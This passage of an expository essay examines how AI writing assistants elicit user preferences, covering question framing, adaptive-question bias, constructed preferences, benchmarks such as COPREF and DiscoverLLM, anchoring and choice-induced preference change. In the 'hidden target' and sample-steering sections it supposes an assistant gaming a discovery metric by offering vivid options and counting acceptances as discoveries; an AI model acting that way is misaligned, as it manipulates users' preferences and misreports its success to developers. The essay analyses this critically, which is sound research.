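The true share is 50 percent. The totals look right because the faulty model predicts exactly the 75 percent that the developer sees. The model now starts the next writer at 0.79 and raises her to 0.94 after a single yes, when the correct figure is still 0.60. CAPE's test results depended mostly on the prior, so a biased prior would mislead a system about every new user, including those who skip the questions.

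Question effects can also produce false correlations in what the system learns. Some people agree with most things an interviewer puts to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. If every question in the data invites a yes, those people will appear to want bluntness, humor and worked examples, and the system would learn that these tastes go together.

### When early errors choose later questions

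An adaptive system uses each answer to pick the next question, which can turn even harmless noise into a bias. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) found this in a popular market research tool for conjoint analysis, a method that estimates what each feature of a product is worth to a customer from her judgments of whole products. The tool shows her two products it predicts she will like about equally, asks how much she prefers one, and uses her answer to choose the next pair.

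Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pocket on a laptop bag is worth 10 to her and a handle is worth 8. The tool first asks her to compare them. Her honest answer would be that the pocket is better by 2, but she makes an error of +3 or −3, each equally likely. The tool then asks about whichever feature now looks less valuable, and this time she answers without error:

| Error in first answer | Next question | Estimate for pocket | Estimate for handle |
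|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (pocket seems better by 5) | Handle | 13 | 8 |
| −3 (handle seems better by 1) | Pocket | 10 | 11 |
| Average | | 11.5 | 9.5 |

Her errors cancel on average, but both estimates are too high because the tool checks the feature that came out low and never the one that came out high. The estimate for the less valuable feature is 19 percent too high, compared with 15 percent for the other. If the tool had always asked about the pocket next, its estimates for the handle would have been 5 or 11, which average to the correct 8.

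In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, this bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions. It disappeared when they kept the same questions but replaced the simulated customers' errors with new ones, which shows that the link between errors and questions caused it. They estimated its typical size at 12 to 18 percent, about as large as the ordinary error in people's answers and too small to affect most business decisions.

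They also compared 88 real customers who got fixed questions about a laptop bag with 80 who got adaptive ones. Answers to the adaptive questions implied that customers would pay $28 for a handle, while answers to the fixed questions implied $16. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups, or people's tendency to use the whole answer scale.

Statisticians often make an individual estimate less noisy by pulling it toward the population average. That didn't help here because the averages were biased too. The tool asks again about a feature mostly when a customer seems to value it little, so those customers are overrepresented in the later answers. In a simulation with varied tastes, pooled estimates were 41 percent too low.

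A reply, *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argues that the problem lies in the analysis. By the likelihood principle, the likelihood contains everything the data reveal about a preference, so a Bayesian analysis can ignore how the questions were chosen. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) adds that the likelihood must properly reflect how the data arose, which is possible if the starting point doesn't depend on the person's choices and the analysis uses all the data. An elicitation loop that starts from a population prior and updates on every answer can meet those conditions when noise is the only problem.

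But a system that leaves out frame effects has the wrong likelihood, so this defense no longer applies. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated what can happen when the model is wrong. A system learned people's attitudes to risk by asking whether they would accept various gambles, assuming that they maximize expected utility. Adaptive questions worked faster than random ones when the simulated people did maximize expected utility, but led to worse predictions when they followed prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people evaluate gains and losses.

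Sloman and colleagues explain this using the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. The line is a reasonable compromise if the points are spread along the whole curve, but if they are bunched at one end, it fits well there and badly everywhere else. Adaptive questioning tends to bunch the points. In CAPE's tests, random questions did almost as well as the best rule, so mixing some in would protect against this with little loss of performance. Random questions would not help if all the questions were biased in the same direction.

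### Randomizing the wording

A system that knows about a bias can allow for it. If it knew that 60 percent of gentle writers say yes to the leading question, it would arrive at the correct 0.60. The question would be less useful, but it would not mislead. Similarly, *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that in simulations of planning, irrational behavior sometimes hindered the inference of goals and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming that people were rational apart from noise did far more harm to the inference than the differences between kinds of irrationality did.

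A developer can measure a frame effect by randomly assigning wordings to users. The groups should want the same things on average, so any gap between their average answers comes from the wording. If one wording averages 7 on the bluntness scale and another averages 4, then b(f₁) − b(f₂) = 3. The experiment doesn't show whether the first wording raises answers by 3, the second lowers them by 3, or both shift them.

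Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, get further by adding assumptions about people. In their example, 40 percent of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in, and 65 percent do when they must opt out. Suppose that customers meet one policy or the other at random and that the default doesn't change what they want. Suppose also that anyone who would choose the same way under both policies really prefers that choice, and that a default never pushes anyone away from itself. Then:

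- 40 percent want to share their data, since they do so against the default
- 35 percent want to keep it private, since they also go against the default
- 25 percent go along with whichever default they meet

Among the 75 percent who are consistent, 53 percent (40/75) prefer to share. The method needs only one choice from each person, which suits a cold start. It doesn't measure what the other 25 percent want, so the share of all customers who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 40 to 65 percent.

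An assistant could apply the same logic to the writer. Agreeing with a leading question is weaker evidence than resisting it. In the worked example, a yes should multiply the odds by only 1.5, while a no should divide them by 4.

If some people do react against the frame, the results can mislead badly. Suppose 10 percent of people always choose option A, 30 percent choose it only under the first frame, 35 percent choose it only under the second, and 25 percent never choose it. A minority therefore chooses A under either frame, 40 percent under the first and 45 percent under the second. But if everyone whose choice depends on the frame prefers A, then 75 percent of people prefer it.

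It is also risky to assume that people who follow the frame want the same things as people who resist it. Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the enrollment default in a company pension plan was strongly related to whether they wanted to join. Correcting for the average effect can also fail for individuals. If a wording adds 4 points to half of all answers and nothing to the rest, subtracting the average of 2 leaves every answer wrong by 2.

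### Trusting each answer less

A developer who can't measure the frame effect could have the system learn less from every answer. Abdulsamad and colleagues derive such a rule from a game. The experimenter chooses questions, and an imaginary opponent changes how the answers arise so as to make them as uninformative as possible, within a fixed limit. The best update against this opponent is

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α,

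where α lies between 0 and 1. At 1 this is Bayes' rule, and near 0 the system learns almost nothing. The same α also changes how the system scores questions, so that it favors those whose value holds up when the model is somewhat wrong.

Weakening each update slows the drift toward false certainty but does not stop it. With α = 0.5, one yes to the leading question moves the writer to 0.68 instead of 0.82, which is closer to the correct 0.60. But three yeses still move her to 0.91, and ten move her above 0.999.

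With α set to 0.27, the system would be right about every independent yes, but after a no it would put the writer at 0.36 instead of the correct 0.20. The leading question makes a yes much less informative than the system assumes and a no only somewhat less, so no single discount is right for both. The developer also has to choose α in advance, which Abdulsamad and colleagues compare to choosing a prior.

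Sloman and colleagues found that assuming people's answers are noisier than they really are also reduces the harm from adaptive questions, but it weakens the conclusions. In their simpler simulations, where the system fitted lines and curves, this assumption removed the harm. Almost all of that improvement came from less confident predictions rather than better questions.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function that can give less weight to surprising data. In tests with outliers and with wrong assumptions about noise, this method tended to beat the standard one. A yes produced by a slanted question fits neither case. The system expects that answer, particularly after several others like it, so if the writer finally objects, her objection could look like the outlier and count for less.

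In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), Tang, Sloman and Kaski instead change which questions a system asks. They split its prediction error into three parts: the gap between the truth and the best model the system could learn, the gap between that model and the one it has learned, and an interaction that can enlarge or offset the other two. Their rule favors questions that are typical of the situations the system will face and whose errors tend to offset those of the model. It outperformed rules that sought only informative questions. However, the choice of questions doesn't change the gap between the truth and the best model the system could learn.

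This analysis can also miss frame effects entirely. When every question has the same slant, a model without a frame term can predict the writer's answers perfectly. The only error is in treating those answers as her preferences, and methods that guard against bad predictions won't correct it.

### What behavior alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which captures what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

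Suppose the writer says yes to both "blunt" and "gentle". She may want nothing in particular and say yes out of habit. She may be fully rational and want what she agrees to each time. Or she may want the opposite of everything she agrees to and always choose wrongly. All three explanations predict the same answers. Watching her for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows an agent's behavior completely.

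When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that absurd explanations like these are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't even distinguish a sensible account of her values from its exact opposite. They also argue informally that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, but they call this a conjecture.

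The answer model has the same problem on a small scale. For any number k,

θ + b(f) = (θ + k) + (b(f) − k).

Suppose the writer's answers average 8 on the bluntness scale under a wording that favors bluntness and 4 under one that favors gentleness. She may want a 6, with each wording moving her answer by 2. She may also want an 8, with only the gentle wording moving her answer, or a 4, with only the blunt wording moving it. Testing every possible wording would not reveal which is true, because the effect of every wording could include the same shift, k.

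Averaging the two answers gives 6, but using that average assumes that the frame effects cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as a bias, which observation alone can't supply. They don't think finding such assumptions is hopeless, because people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes and so must already share some. The assistant could also ask the writer which answer was right, but that question would frame her reply too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

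If the blunt wording adds 3 and the gentle one subtracts only 1, the average is 1 too high. Adding more wordings can reduce only the part of the slant that differs between them. If an assistant asks about bluntness before the writer has seen any feedback, she may give a bolder answer than she would with a harsh comment in front of her. Every wording shares that slant, so averaging doesn't remove it.

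Averaging also works only if θ exists independently of the frame. If the writer constructs her answer from the question, the model becomes y = g(f) + ε, and the average depends on which wordings the developer chose. The developer can partly check this by comparing the averages from two separately chosen sets of wordings. If the averages differ, at least one of them is not θ, but matching averages could come from either a steady preference or a slant shared by both sets.

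## Helping users form preferences they do not yet have

Suppose the assistant asks the writer, "Do you want comments on narrative distance?" Narrative distance is how closely the narration follows a character's thoughts, and a first-time writer has probably never heard of it. She might say yes to be agreeable. She has no preference to report, so rewording the question wouldn't help. But she might form one if the assistant explained the term or showed her the same paragraph told from close up and from far away. Some researchers therefore argue that a system should sometimes help a person form a preference before recording it.

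### Architecture and archaeology

Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, brought this view into AI research on elicitation. They borrowed a metaphor from the decision researchers Payne, Bettman and Schkade, who had likened elicitation to architecture, which builds something new, rather than archaeology, which uncovers what is already there. Payne and colleagues had also proposed a "building code" for good elicitation. For example, people tend to avoid trade-offs, so an interviewer should make them face some and then show them what their answers imply about how much each thing matters to them.

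Carenini and Poole think the code suits some purposes better than others. A company that wants to predict what customers will buy should leave the customers' biases alone and ask questions under conditions like those in the shop, where the same biases will affect their choices. Someone who wants to help a person decide well should try to remove those biases. An assistant has both aims, since it tries to guess which comments the writer will like and to help her work out what feedback her essay needs.

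Carenini and Poole mainly warn against inferring a user's preferences from only a few questions. One method, proposed by other researchers, uses the answers to place each new user in a cluster of people with similar preferences and then adjusts that cluster's profile to fit her. CAPE similarly asks about five criteria and predicts the other ten. Carenini and Poole accept that such a profile could match what a full interview would have produced. But the user would have skipped the thinking that a full interview prompts, so she may not understand or accept advice based on preferences she never formed. They suggest choosing questions partly for how much they help the user think, or explaining the advice in enough detail for her to catch up. They ran no experiment, so it is unclear how often people reject good advice for this reason.

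They also recommended value-focused thinking, a method the decision analyst Ralph Keeney set out in 1992. It asks people to work out what they value before they consider their options, whereas they usually start with the options in front of them and ask which is best. Under this method, someone who gets an attractive job offer would first work out what she values in a job, then consider which jobs to look for, including ones nobody has offered her.

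Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which a person wants for their own sake, from means objectives, which help to achieve something else. In traffic policy, saving lives is fundamental and reducing drunk driving is a means. For the writer, blunt comments are probably a means. Her fundamental objective may be to get the essay published, or to have her sister recognize herself in it. An assistant can keep her options open by first asking "What do you want this essay to do?" instead of "Blunt or gentle?", which limits her to two.

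The method also includes a way to find objectives that a person has overlooked. If her preference about one thing depends on the level of another, an objective is probably missing from the list. Someone whose view of this year's unemployment rate depends on last year's may really care about how many people lose their jobs. If the writer wants blunt comments on structure only when her deadline is far off, she may care about having time to fix what the assistant finds.

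### What people leave off their lists

Asking an open question about goals assumes that people can list them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this on business students. Participants wrote down their objectives for an important decision, then ticked every relevant objective on a prepared list of about 30. They also marked which ticked items matched objectives they had already written.

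| Decision | Participants | Ticked and already written | Ticked but not written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people had left out more than half of the objectives they later ticked. Many of the missing ones were important to them. When the executive students ranked their top ten objectives a week later, 35 percent put one first that they had not written down. The internship students faced a real choice and had a week to think about it, but their lists were no more complete. They rated the objectives they missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had written.

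Keeney saw the same thing at Seagate Software, where he interviewed 12 executives for roughly an hour each about the new company's aims. Together they named 39 objectives and later agreed that the combined list captured those aims, but each executive had mentioned only 14 on average.

The prepared lists may have created some of these objectives instead of reminding people of them. To test this, the researchers asked the internship students to rate an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students did not endorse everything they saw. But mentoring is an odd goal for a summer intern, and the students had already ticked nearly all the other items they rated. They might have adopted a more plausible objective much more readily. The number of missed objectives also depends on the list, since people would probably have ticked more items on a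 longer one. Bond and colleagues did not test whether people with fuller lists make better decisions.

### Reacting to examples

A prepared list works only if somebody knows in advance what might matter. In example critiquing, the system shows complete options and the user says what is wrong with them. In *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, Faltings, Pu and Zhang (2005) point out that people often notice a preference only when an option violates it. A traveler may not think to rule out an airport until he sees an itinerary with a connection there.

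Direct questions can also produce answers that misrepresent a user's goal. Suppose the traveler needs to arrive by 15:00, but the system asks when he wants to leave. He assumes the trip takes five hours with a change of planes, so he says 10:00. The system then misses a new direct flight that leaves at 12:30 and lands at 14:30, because it recorded a means objective, the departure time, that he based on an outdated belief about flights.

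Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, illustrate the method with a student looking for housing. These are four of the seven options:

| Option | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| C | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| D | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

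At first the student says only that she wants low rent, so the system shows her A. She sees the furniture and realizes she wants an unfurnished place. The system adds this to her preferences and shows her B. She notices how far B is from the university, so she asks for something within ten minutes of it and gets C, which suits her best. If the system had asked whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment, she might have said "apartment" because apartments are usually unfurnished, and C would have dropped down the ranking.

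The examples need variety. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only standard models of about the same size, and never learn that she would pay more for a light one. Viappiani and colleagues had their system also suggest options that might bring out a preference the user hadn't stated. In a study with 40 people, these suggestions improved decision accuracy by up to 78 percent without much extra effort. A decision counted as accurate if the person kept her choice after reviewing all the options.

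*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) applies the idea to writing. It had a language model produce 30 versions of a text, found the main ways in which they differed, and turned these into sliders with labels such as "Formality" and "Vividness". All 16 participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't put this into words until a slider called "Dissonance" appeared. Revision also felt easier with the sliders, though participants split evenly over whether they would rather use them or ordinary prompts for their own writing.

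The sliders can only adjust qualities that already vary across the model's outputs. If all 30 versions are sentimental, the writer won't get a slider for restraint. In a small follow-up, eight other people found 81 percent of DimSteer's labels useful, compared with 84 percent of the labels another language model had proposed for the same tasks. The two sets overlapped, and a writer can have many useful things to adjust, which may partly explain why both figures were high. Still, people seem to see merit in most sensible suggestions, so "yes, I want that" is weak evidence that they wanted it before.

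### Which features need more than a question

Examples don't solve every problem. A shopper can look at two sweaters without learning how viscose differs from lyocell. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, propose a model called COPREF that matches the kind of help to the kind of feature. They borrow three categories from economics:

| Feature | What the person needs | Sweater example |
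|---|---|---|
| Search | A question, because she already knows what she wants | Size |
| Experience | Examples, because she knows it when she sees it | Neckline, for some people |
| Credence | An explanation, because she lacks the background knowledge | Viscose or lyocell |

In COPREF, a user starts with preferences about only a few features. After each message from the system, she gains a preference about every feature the message raised in a suitable way. For example, if fabric is a credence feature for her, she forms a preference about it when the system explains it, but not when the system only asks about it. Once she has formed a preference, she never loses or changes it.

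To test these categories, Saracay and colleagues gave 25 people a questionnaire about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, though not with the same features. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation.

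Saracay and colleagues describe these preferences as "unlocked", but the study only tested whether people typed something when asked again. Nobody had to answer a second time without help, so some people might have answered without it. The study also didn't test whether the preferences lasted, or whether other examples would have led to different ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations, and an explanation that mentioned itching before warmth could easily have changed what people wrote about wool.

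The researchers then built a benchmark, COSHOP, with 300 simulated shoppers. Each shopper has a target, an item of clothing, film or book that a real person bought or rated highly. A language model talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalog and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by that point. The score is the share of shoppers who end up with their target:

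| Model | Clothing | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The stronger models had more trouble learning shoppers' preferences than searching the catalog. With the shopper's full preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28 percent after a conversation. No model brought out more than 54 percent of the shoppers' preferences. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples. However, they almost never explained a technical feature, even though their instructions summarized the three categories. GPT-5.2 ended 37 percent of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said clearly.

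Making the examples more informative, by replacing the models' descriptions of items with complete ones, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 36 to 46 percent. Stronger models than those tested now exist and may do better.

The benchmark is also harsher than real shopping in some ways, because only one item counts as correct, while a real customer might be happy with dozens. The researchers assigned features to categories by comparing each person's purchases with the catalog. This made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers in the book test, although most readers could name an author they like without an explanation.

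### Wishes that become more specific

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models to help people who start with only a vague idea of what they want. They describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and wants a "unique tone". When the assistant asks what kind of tone, he doesn't know. He finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant. After several turns, he realizes he wants an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

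Their simulated users have a tree of intents that runs from general to specific, such as "an animal", then "a pet", then "a cat". A language model builds each tree by taking an existing text, listing its characteristics and making them gradually more abstract. At the start, the user knows only a few general intents. Write Iₜ for the intents she knows at turn t and R(Iₜ) for the next, more specific ones on the tree. After the assistant's reply, she knows

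Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {intents in R(Iₜ) that the reply asked about or satisfied}.

A user can discover that she wants a cat in her story by reading a draft that has one. Reading several stories about dogs can also help, since she may gradually realize that a dog isn't right. The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered intent and loses up to one point for a long reply.

Kim and colleagues used these rewards to train two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families. In creative writing, the best version of Qwen scored 45 percent on intent discovery, compared with 39 percent for the same model with instructions to help users explore. In technical writing, training did not improve Llama's score. The original Qwen nearly always responded to vague feedback by revising the same draft, while the best trained version alternated between offering several options and developing one.

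The researchers also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Among people who used the trained model, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original and 72 percent for the one with instructions. If each group had 25 people, the difference between the trained model and the original was one person. The trained model's users were also more satisfied with the finished text and reached high satisfaction sooner. Some said that it "knew my needs" or had anticipated their thoughts, though others found its options overwhelming.

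### The hidden target

COPREF and DiscoverLLM allow for users who cannot yet say what they want, whereas the simulated users in most earlier tests always could. But both still give the user a hidden target. In COPREF, the user's preferred fabric is whatever the target sweater is made of, and an explanation can only reveal that preference. In DiscoverLLM, a user whose tree leads to a cat will never settle for a dog. The critiquing algorithms in *Constructive Preference Elicitation* (2018) can add criteria that a person discovers during the process, but they also assume a "true, unobserved" utility function.

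A hidden target makes it possible to score a conversation, but it also means the assistant can't influence what the simulated user wants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant in their model can bring out only what users are already disposed toward, while real users may construct an intent entirely from what the assistant shows them. An assistant could therefore learn to offer vivid, specific options and treat each acceptance as a discovery. That would be correct in the simulation, where the user accepts only what is on her tree, but a real person might accept whatever option came first.

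Kim and colleagues checked the assumption that people rarely abandon an intent within one conversation. Users clearly reversed a preference in only 4 of 75 human conversations, for example by asking for free verse and later for rhyme. This supports the assumption, but it doesn't show that the intents existed beforehand, because a person who adopts the assistant's first suggestion and sticks with it won't reverse either.

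### How samples could steer the writer

Suppose the assistant shows the writer three versions of a comment on her essay and asks which she prefers. On a scale of bluntness from 1 to 10, one assistant shows versions at 2, 4 and 6, and another shows versions at 5, 7 and 9. Compare a writer who wants a 6 with one who has no preference and picks the middle version because it seems reasonable:

| Versions shown | Writer who wants a 6 | Writer with no preference |
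|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5, 7, 9 | 5 or 7 | 7 |
| All six, a week later | 6 | 4 or 7 if her first choice stuck, otherwise 5 or 6 |

The writer with no preference may sincerely say "Yes, that's what I wanted" whether she is shown a 4 or a 7. Each assistant would record that it had discovered her preference, and COPREF's measure of progress would count both as successes. One set of samples isn't enough to tell her apart from a writer who had wanted a 4 or a 7 all along.

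The samples also determine which features she thinks about. If they differ only in bluntness, she will form a view about bluntness. If one discusses structure and another word choice, she may decide she cares about structure and never consider tone. Letting her react to examples avoids some of the problems with direct questions, but the choice of examples still frames the preferences she forms.

### Telling discovery from influence

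A developer could test for this by randomly assigning new writers to the gentler or the blunter set, then showing everyone all six versions a week later. As with randomized wordings, any remaining gap would come from what the groups saw first. In the example, if a share s of the writers stick with the middle version of their first set and the rest choose the same whichever set they saw, the gap is

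s × (7 − 4) = 3s.

A gap of 0.6 points could mean that the first samples decided the answer for 20 percent of writers or that they moved every writer by 0.6 points, and the averages can't show which. If the gap is large at first and gone a week later, the samples had only a temporary effect, but an assistant that saved the first answer would still have the wrong profile. The test would also miss any slant that both sets of samples share, such as the style of the language model that wrote them.

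None of the studies of COPREF, DiscoverLLM or DimSteer included this comparison. *The Synthesis of Preference* notes a similar gap in decision research, where most experiments do not test whether an effect lasts.

Later satisfaction is an imperfect alternative test because choosing something can change what a person values. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked people to choose between two job offers and measured how much they valued features of the jobs before, during and after the decision. As people decided, they came to place more value on the features of the job they eventually chose and less on those of the other job. A writer who picks the gentle comment may likewise come to value encouragement more and be pleased with her choice, though she might have been just as pleased with the blunt one.

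Waiting before asking again would help if such shifts fade quickly, but the evidence is mixed. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one study in which constructed preferences lasted for years and another, by Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in which they faded within minutes. So a preference that disappears by next week probably came from the conversation, but one that survives could have come from either the writer or the samples.

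Endorsement after seeing the alternatives is stronger evidence, and Viappiani and colleagues measured accuracy this way. A student who has reviewed every listing and still wants the studio has at least not missed anything in the catalog, but she may be defending a choice she already made. The evidence would be more convincing if students who started from different listings ended up choosing the same one. There is no complete catalog of feedback on an essay, so the writer can only compare a wider range of samples, which somebody still has to choose.

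Even a lasting difference between the groups would not prove that the assistant had manipulated anyone. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that constructing a preference is not irrational in itself, and that standard tests of rationality wrongly assume that the choice context contains no relevant information. A first-time writer who sees only blunt samples may reasonably conclude that editors talk this way and that she should get used to it. The developer could check whether this happened by telling both groups how editors usually comment and that the first samples were chosen at random. If the gap closes, the writers had been drawing mistaken conclusions from the samples. If it remains, the samples changed their preferences in some other way, though the test would not show whether that influence was legitimate.

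## How early answers become lasting profiles

Suppose a writer says yes to a leading question in her first session, and the assistant records that she wants blunt feedback. A month later its comments are still blunt, and she says they suit her. She may have come to want bluntness because she once said she did. Or her tastes may not have changed, and the saved profile has kept the assistant from showing her anything gentler. Both are cases of lock-in, where an early answer persists after the reason for trusting it has gone. Deleting the profile would solve the problem only in the second case.

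### Questions that teach people what matters

In 2003 the marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray tested whether an electronic recommendation agent can influence shoppers through the product features it asks about. In a controlled experiment, people gave a feature more weight in their purchases when the agent asked about it than when the agent left it out, other things being equal. The effect could also carry over into later choices they made without the agent. A stored profile can't explain those later choices, so something about the shoppers must have changed.

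The change may be rational, since a shopper might conclude that a shop asks about the features that matter most. But an assistant that opens with three questions about tone could teach the writer to judge feedback by its tone. She might then keep doing so with another assistant that has no record of her answers.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

An early answer can also set the scale for later ones. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

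Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although these arbitrary digits affected the amounts, students ranked the products sensibly, with more than 95 percent valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. She is first asked whether she would pay $25, a price taken from the last two digits of her Social Security number. She could go either way on the average wine, but if she happens to say yes, she will also say yes to the rare one. When she then names her highest prices, she will stay consistent with that first yes, so both prices will be above $25 and the rare wine's will be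 higher.

If this account is right, the first number a person sees should matter more than later ones. To test this, the researchers played three different unpleasant sounds to 44 students. After each sound, they asked whether the student would listen again for a certain payment, then asked for the lowest payment she would accept. The suggested payments rose for one group and fell for the other:

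| Suggested payments, in order | First sound | Second sound | Third sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¢, 50¢, 90¢ | 33.5¢ | 43.5¢ | 45.3¢ |
| 90¢, 50¢, 10¢ | 72.8¢ | 63.2¢ | 63.1¢ |

By the third sound, both groups had seen the same three numbers. The students who had just seen 90 cents still asked for less than those who had just seen 10 cents, because they had started lower. If they had treated the numbers as information and applied Bayes' rule, the order would not have mattered.

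Practice did not remove the effect. In an experiment with 132 people, those who started from 10 cents and those who started from 50 cents showed no sign of converging over nine trials. In another, people in groups of six to eight bid against one another for the chance to earn money by listening. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from 10 cents stayed apart from those that had started from $1.

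An assistant could cause something similar with a bluntness slider that starts at 8. The writer moves it to 7, then sets comments on plot to 8 and comments on grammar to 6, because she cares more about plot. If the slider had started at 3, she might have set all three four points lower, in the same order. Either way, she could pass Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency checks for repeated and related questions. Consistency doesn't prove that a profile is valid because, as Ariely and colleagues point out, a person who remembers her earlier choices and keeps later ones in line with them can satisfy the standard tests of rational choice without revealing any true preference.

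The writer's ranking may still deserve some trust. In an experiment with 90 students, social security numbers affected how much payment they demanded to hear an annoying sound, but not where they ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Her 7 could likewise be arbitrary even if she really wants tougher comments on plot than on grammar.

### How strong the first number is

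Researchers disagree about the size of this effect. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated parts of the original study. According to a summary, *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015), they found that the first number had some influence, but only about half as much as before. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in a Data Colada blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones and that Maniadis and colleagues had misread them as a failure to replicate.

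Another attempt, by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, found "very weak anchoring effects" for common market goods, according to an abstract quoted by Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*. But *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* lists studies by several other teams in which an initial number changed how much people valued lotteries and public goods.

An arbitrary number probably influences some valuations, but the threefold difference for the keyboard is not a reliable estimate of the usual effect. None of these studies tested an assistant's settings. A slider's starting point might have more influence than a social security number, because users could take it for a recommendation.

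### Liking what one has chosen

Psychologists have long believed that people come to like an option more because they chose it. In the classic design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and rate them all again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of writers all rate a blunt comment and a gentle one at 5. Half of them really value the blunt comment at 6 and the gentle one at 4, and the other half the reverse, but the first ratings missed this. Each writer chooses her favorite and then rates both comments accurately. The chosen comment's rating rises by a point and the rejected one's falls by a point. Each writer's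 preferences stayed the same throughout, and her choice only revealed which way her first ratings were wrong.

Chen and Risen proved that ratings of chosen and rejected items will move apart, even if choosing doesn't change preferences, whenever people's preferences partly guide their ratings and choices but the ratings measure those preferences imperfectly. They also had some participants rate the items twice before choosing. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which could not have caused the movement.

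Later experiments avoid the problem, and their results suggest that choosing does change preferences by a modest amount. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that selective publication explained the effect.

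Choosing may not change people's preferences when the choice is obvious. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) used real payments and controlled people's first choices without deceiving them. One lottery offered a 32 percent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants first compared lotteries like this one with slightly worse versions, such as one with a 27 percent chance of the same prize, so they chose the originals. Others compared them with slightly better versions and rejected the originals. Everyone then chose between each original and a new lottery that was better in some ways and worse in others.

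Across eight such pairs, people who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had earlier rejected them. With a difference this small among 586 people, a sizable effect is unlikely.

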